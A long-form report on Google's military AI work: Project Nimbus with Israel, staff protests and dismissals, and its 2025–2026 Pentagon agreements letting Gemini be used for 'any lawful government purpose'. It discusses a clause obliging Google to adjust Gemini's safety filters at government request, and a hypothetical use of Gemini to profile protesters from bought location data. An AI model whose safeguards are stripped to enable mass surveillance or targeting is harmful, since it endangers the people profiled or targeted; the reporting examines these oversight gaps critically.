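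Israel's demand for Google's AI grew after the war in Gaza began. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported on documents showing that a Google Cloud employee had escalated Defense Ministry requests for more access soon after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The ministry urgently wanted to expand its use of Vertex, Google's platform for building AI applications, according to Middle East Eye. JNS, a Jewish news agency, also mentions Gemini among the tools Google rushed to provide. The documents don't establish how soldiers used the tools or whether Google's AI played any part in a particular strike.

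Google's wording is so narrow that much of it could be true anyway. For example, an army's payroll is a military workload that is not relevant to weapons, and "directed at" describes Google's purpose rather than the customer's use. According to Google's internal reports, Nimbus was for unclassified work from the Defense Ministry and Shin Bet, while classified work would go to a separate contract code-named Natrolite. Google did not respond when The Intercept asked whether it was involved in Natrolite.

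Google's claim about sensitive work is harder to defend. Israel "may make any use of any service" in the supplier's catalogue, and the marketplace rules let agencies move "vital systems of high sensitivity level" to the cloud. Google was describing the use it hoped for, as it had when it called its Maven work "non-offensive", but this time it had agreed not to hold the customer to that use.

The most recent disclosure concerns Amazon, which is also a Nimbus supplier. In November 2026 The Guardian, citing leaked documents and military sources, reported that the Israeli army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to analyse images of Palestinians with facial recognition, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. This is not evidence that Google hosted anything similar. Separately, +972 reported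 in 2024 that the army was using facial recognition in Google Photos to identify Palestinians in Gaza. Google Photos is a consumer product and requires no Nimbus contract. Google would not tell The Intercept whether it allowed the army to use the product this way.

### The warnings before signing

Google knew about these risks when it bid. Its lawyers warned that its cloud services could help Israel violate human rights, for instance in the West Bank (Calma, 2024, *Internal Google documents reveal early human rights concerns over controversial Project Nimbus*, citing the Times). Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google hired to vet the deal, recommended withholding machine learning and AI from the Israeli military. It is hard to see how Google could have followed that advice under a contract that barred it from restricting services. By 2022, Google's full set of cloud AI tools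 was available to the Defense Ministry.

Google's staff had also recommended getting further assurances from Israel, but it is unclear whether anyone obtained them. According to the internal report on the bid, Thomas Kurian, the chief executive of Google Cloud, would personally approve the contract and accept its risks.

The warnings could matter in court. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that a plaintiff might have a case by showing that Google knew, or should have known, that its software risked aiding serious abuses. Such a case would be hard to win, because only states have binding human rights duties under international law and there is almost no precedent for holding a software supplier complicit in an army's crimes. In 2025 Alphabet's board opposed a shareholder proposal for an independent audit of such risks. It cited the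 company's existing oversight and its AI Principles, from which Google had removed the weapons and surveillance exclusions a few months earlier.

### The sit-ins and the dismissals

Google employees had protested against Nimbus before the war in Gaza, and two resigned over it in the spring of 2024. On 16 April, staff held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to demand that the company cancel the contract. In Sunnyvale they occupied Kurian's office. Police arrested nine protesters that evening.

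Google fired 28 employees the next day and more over the following week, about 50 in total. Google said the protesters had taken over office space and physically kept colleagues from working, and that it had confirmed that everyone it fired was involved. It also denied their claim that Israel was using Nimbus for lethal purposes in Gaza.

On 29 April the workers filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces the right to organise at work. Associated Press' *Fired Google workers ousted over Israeli contract protests file complaint* reported that it covered about 50 people whom Google had fired or put on leave. The workers accused Google of punishing "participation (or perceived participation) in a peaceful, non-disruptive protest", as quoted in Claims Journal. The word "perceived" implies that some of them had not taken part.

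The fired workers' case faces two difficulties. American labour law protects collective action over pay and working conditions, and an employer can argue that its choice of customers is neither. The workers answered that the protest was "directly and explicitly connected" to the conditions of their work. They also have to show that occupying an executive's office was not disruptive. Google's position looks stronger on that point, at least against the workers who were in the office.

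The NLRB set no timetable, and the outcome remains unclear. Its case page *Google/Alphabet* (2024) lists a charge from Manhattan as open, but that charge was filed on 11 June 2024, six weeks after the sit-in workers' charge, and may concern something else.

### The DeepMind letter

In a letter dated 16 May 2024, a month after the sit-ins, about 200 Google DeepMind employees, some 5% of the laboratory, called on Google to drop its military contracts, according to Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts*. They worried that Google's cloud business was selling DeepMind's technology to armed forces, despite the promise DeepMind had obtained in 2014.

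The signatories pointed out that Google's statement on Nimbus did not deny that the technology enabled violence, or surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", a phrase from the 2018 AI Principles. One signatory told TIME that the statement was "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser".

At a staff meeting in June, Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service and acceptable use policy bound cloud customers. The first assurance did not cover a general model that DeepMind built and Google Cloud then sold to an army. It was doubtful that the second held for Nimbus, because Israel had adjusted terms. Google did not end its military contracts.

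### What had changed since 2018

Google let staff organise against Maven on its own mailing lists and in its own meetings, and then let the contract lapse. It became stricter in 2019, when it told employees not to let political arguments disrupt the working day and cut its TGIF meetings from weekly to monthly. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that Google also fired several activists that autumn, saying they had breached information security rules. Laurence Berland, one of them, said any employee could open the documents in question. In December 2020 the labour board's officials issued a complaint accusing Google of illegally firing him and another activist, Kathryn Spiers, according to Abril (2020).

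The firings of 2024 don't by themselves prove that Google had stopped tolerating dissent, because the Maven protesters mostly wrote letters and the Nimbus protesters occupied offices. It is fairer to compare the Maven letter with the DeepMind letter. Google didn't fire the DeepMind signatories as a group, but it gave them only reassurances, whereas the Maven signatories had won a decision not to renew the contract. The DeepMind signatories, about 200 people at one laboratory, had less influence than thousands across the company. Their request was also much harder to grant, because Google could leave Maven by letting the contract expire, while leaving Nimbus early meant breaking a contract that Israel had written to prevent an early exit.

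Google defends the stricter approach as necessary for the company to function. Pichai blamed leaks for the change to TGIF, since executives could not speak candidly if their answers reached reporters after every meeting. In a memo two days after the sit-ins, he told staff that Google was a business, and not a place to make colleagues feel unsafe or to fight over disruptive issues. That is a fair reason to remove people from an executive's office, but a weaker one for limiting discussion of which armies the company serves, especially when employees' questions may expose problems that its own reviewers can't see.

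At a question session on 30 October 2024, an employee asked Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, how the company made sure its Nimbus work was consistent with its AI Principles. Walker said that everything on Google's public cloud was subject to its acceptable use policy and terms of service, according to a transcript that The Intercept obtained. He did not mention the adjusted terms, which were already public in Israel's contract documents.

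## Gemini at the Pentagon: the agreements of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, five months after dropping its rule against developing AI for weapons, Google agreed to build prototype AI tools for the Pentagon. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed similar agreements that month. Each of the four agreements had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon committed only about $2 million to Google at signing.

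### More than a model

The details of the work were not public until September 2026, when The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The article draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, that the outlet had sued to obtain. The stated aim of the work was to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

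Google agreed to advise the Pentagon as well as supply it. It would help shape the strategy of the Pentagon's AI office, brief officials on how adversaries use AI, and lead seminars on deploying AI responsibly. Its engineers and policy experts would join tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. In return, Google could receive data sets for testing models on military tasks and briefings on the Pentagon's operations and plans.

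All four companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. The Pentagon had some reason to ask the companies, since developers know things about their next models that outsiders don't, but it would need someone else to check the forecasts.

The Pentagon hoped the exchanges would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge, concluded that company engineers were working in close coordination with the military on AI for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The passages that The Intercept quotes don't establish that Google's engineers were doing this. Autonomous systems include supply vehicles as well as weapons, and the Pentagon blacked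 out its descriptions of the products it added later. But the passages complicate Google's 2026 claim that it was only supplying existing commercial models, because in 2025 it had agreed to help adapt its AI to military problems.

### GenAI.mil

Gemini reached ordinary Pentagon staff in December 2025 through GenAI.mil, an internal portal for generative AI. The Pentagon planned to open the portal to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Gemini was the first model on it and the only one for almost nine months, until the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three have Level 5 authorisation.

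An official told Vincent that the Pentagon wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", or dependence on one supplier. The new models also reduce Google's bargaining power, since Pentagon staff who lost access to Gemini could now switch to another model on the same portal.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days, until 8 July, to accept "any lawful use" terms. These terms let the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the supplier's own policy prohibits. According to press reports that Alex Turner shared with his DeepMind colleagues in February, Google had apparently already accepted the terms for unclassified work and removed some of Gemini's restrictions.

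Anthropic refused, wanting its contract to prohibit domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that restricts the use of a company's products in government or defence work. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) dates the designation to 27 February. Until then, the government had used it only against foreign companies. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon in August, but an appeals court upheld a parallel designation on 25 September.

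Google therefore negotiated knowing what could happen if it refused. The staff protests of 2018 may no longer have influenced Google's management, but they still worried the Pentagon. The New York Times reported in March that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had left Maven and because several of its researchers had just signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

### The amendment of 27 April

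The two sides signed at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, according to an unnamed person cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google confirmed that it had amended its Pentagon contract. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), a Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" wording. The other clauses are public only because The Information, a technology news site, reported them from an unnamed source. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the classified agreement, and the government appears not to have released it by early December.

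The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The law is the only firm limit, and the government's lawyers initially decide what is lawful. Turner reminded colleagues that the Pentagon had claimed it was legal to kill more than 150 people in strikes off the coast of Venezuela.

According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the parties agree that Gemini "is not intended for, and should not be used for", mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons, including "target selection". The clause ends with the qualification "without appropriate human oversight and control".

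Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks this sentence has no legal force. He argues in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* that "should not" marks a use as unwelcome but does not make it a breach of contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, adds that "appropriate" oversight does not necessarily require a human to step in after a target is identified and before the order to fire. The oversight qualification may also apply to surveillance, in which case the sentence would not even discourage mass surveillance that someone was overseeing.

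The sentence may be a weakened version of language Google requested. Staff organisers cited in AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) said Google had proposed wording during the negotiations that would prevent both uses.

The agreement gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". In theory Google could still object to an unlawful decision, but it would first have to find out about it, which Anthropic's experience suggests is hard. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

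**Safety filters.** Google must "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request", according to 9to5Google. These settings and filters make a model decline certain requests, or block them before it answers. They are the only limit in the agreement that could stop a use Google doesn't know about. Bullock reads the clause as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that prevents the government from doing something lawful. The word "assist" might give Google some room to argue over how to make a change, but Google has no veto, so it is hard to see how it could refuse one.

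Google describes the service as API access, meaning that the customer's software sends requests to the model and gets answers back. A supplier could normally monitor those requests. Turner guesses that Gemini runs on servers inside the government's own secure facilities, with no connection to Google. This is plausible, because Google sells a disconnected system authorised for secret data. Google's statement mentions access "including on Google infrastructure", which doesn't settle where the classified work takes place.

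### One case: data bought from brokers

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence office buys phone location records from a data broker, loads them onto a classified network, and asks Gemini to work out which Americans attended a series of protests, where they live and whom they meet.

The purchase is probably lawful. American law restricts the government's power to search people and intercept their communications, but legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that agencies can buy data already for sale and feed it to an AI system. If so, the work falls within "any lawful government purpose".

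Google might say that this is domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon could answer that it is analysing records it already owns, or that an analyst's review of the results is appropriate oversight. On Bullock's reading, the Pentagon would not have broken the contract even if Google won that argument.

Gemini might refuse to compile the profiles. The office could then ask Google to adjust the filter. That request might be the only sign Google got that something was happening, and the reported clauses don't require the Pentagon to explain it. Google could presumably try to leave the contract, but the press reports don't describe its right to do so.

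The concern about weapons is less immediate. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too slow and too large to run inside a drone. But they can already help people choose targets. According to The Intercept, US Central Command used Anthropic's model for "target identification" in Iran. The researcher was more worried about the precedent for later, more capable systems.

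### How OpenAI's terms compare

OpenAI also accepted "all lawful use", in an agreement reportedly finalised on 27 February, but it appears to have kept more control than Google. It says it retains "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). If its model refused to profile the protesters, OpenAI could leave the refusal in place. Bullock told Nolan that OpenAI also seemed to have a contractual guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, which Google lacks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

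That evidence is incomplete. Bullock noted that less of OpenAI's contract was public, so other clauses could undermine its assurances. The papers released to The Intercept include an OpenAI amendment with a section headed "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it. The papers on Google contain no such section, but this is weak evidence about the April agreement because The Intercept had not yet received Google's classified contract.

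Two of the released documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. OpenAI and the Pentagon both said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract had no such provision. If that is right, OpenAI avoided a term much like the one Google reportedly accepted two months later.

### The case for the agreement

Kent Walker defended the company in a memo to staff on 28 April (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* quotes his argument that working with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies". Google also told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military. But Nolan's DeepMind source said that the memo did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement, which many colleagues still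 didn't know existed.

Google said publicly that it was one of a "broad consortium" of companies supporting national security. It listed logistics, cybersecurity, translation for diplomats, fleet maintenance and the protection of critical infrastructure as examples of its work. It called API access to commercial models, on industry-standard terms, "a responsible approach", and said it remained committed to a consensus that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The uses Google listed are sensible, and many could save lives or money, but the terms allow many others, as with Nimbus.

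Google could also point to OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, which all agreed to similar terms, according to Nolan, and Anthropic had shown the risk of refusing.

The Pentagon says it doesn't want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or use fully autonomous weapons. It objects to a private company having the final say over how it uses what it buys, and argues that it needs "all lawful uses" wording to stay flexible in operations. There is a good democratic argument for this, since voters can't remove Google's chief executive as they can a government. A commander also shouldn't have to worry that a supplier will switch off a tool during a battle.

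The argument works best where the law already sets sensible limits. It is much weaker for the bought location records, because the law does not yet address what AI can do with them. The critics' reading and the Pentagon's both leave the decision to the government, but the two sides disagree about whether existing law restrains it enough. Tillipman calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and considers it "profoundly inadequate". Axios reported that Congress was far from passing limits on military AI when Google signed. Turner argued that Google could have lobbied for such limits even if it felt forced to accept the Pentagon's terms.

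### The letter and Turner's alternative

On the day of the signing, more than 600 Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to reject all classified work. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed, according to AFP. The signatories argued that harmful uses could occur on a classified network "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They also thought the safeguards Google had proposed were unenforceable, because Pentagon policy prohibits outside entities from controlling its AI systems.

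A complete refusal would have solved the problem of visibility. It would also have prevented Gemini's use in classified translation and cyber defence, which few of the signatories are likely to have found objectionable. Turner, who had spent two months working on a narrower restriction, signed although he didn't think a complete refusal was the right one.

His 25-page proposal called for contract limits and a new review body. The limits would have banned both autonomous targeting without human control and the profiling of people who were not specific targets, but allowed uses such as missile defence. Audits would have checked compliance without exposing military secrets.

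Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, would have appointed the review body. Google Cloud would have held two of its seven seats, members would have recused themselves from reviewing their own deals, and a review could have delayed a deal by at most ten days. The body could not have blocked a contract. It would have advised Dean and Pichai privately, and a yearly report to all of Google's AI staff would have disclosed any cases in which they overruled it. Google could have dissolved the body only after giving notice and disclosing any unresolved findings. This requirement was meant to prevent the kind of quiet change Google had made to its AI Principles.

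According to Turner, Dean did not take up the idea of leading the body. Hassabis referred the proposal to two senior policy staff in April, but Turner received no assessment before Google signed.

Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. Google would then have had to walk away, so the proposal depended on executives willing to lose the contract. The audits would also have needed the Pentagon's cooperation. The review body was more practical, since Google could have created it without anyone's permission. It would at least have told staff when executives overruled an ethical objection.

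### Resignations and a union vote

René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned in June. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reports that he said Google's management had lost its moral compass and that his decision had become "unavoidable". Turner left the same month. He had reasoned early in his campaign that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen to a few people it could hardly replace.

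Dean was the person he most had in mind. In 2018 Dean had signed the pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 he signed the court brief for Anthropic. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Dean did leave Google in August, to found Discovery Loop with three colleagues. No public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon agreement.

Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Liguori, a research engineer, had joined in 2023 and worked at first on routing power more efficiently through electrical grids. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she said that Project Nimbus had first made her question her role. The day after the April agreement became public, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. In a farewell letter, she urged colleagues to "stay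 human" and argued that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would be a "net evil", so stricter contract terms might not have kept her.

Other staff are trying to gain influence without leaving. Steinhorn (2026) reported on 1 December, in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that DeepMind employees in London would soon vote on a union that would negotiate for 1,200 people. The Israeli military's use of Google's technology in Gaza motivated much of the effort. The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially technology that could help armies automate killing or governments conduct surveillance.

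Such a right would protect an engineer whose manager assigned her to a targeting tool. It would do less for an engineer who works on Gemini in general, because she can't know which of her improvements the Pentagon will use, or for what. To help her, the union would have to win a say in which customers get the model and on what terms, a decision Google has so far reserved for its executives.
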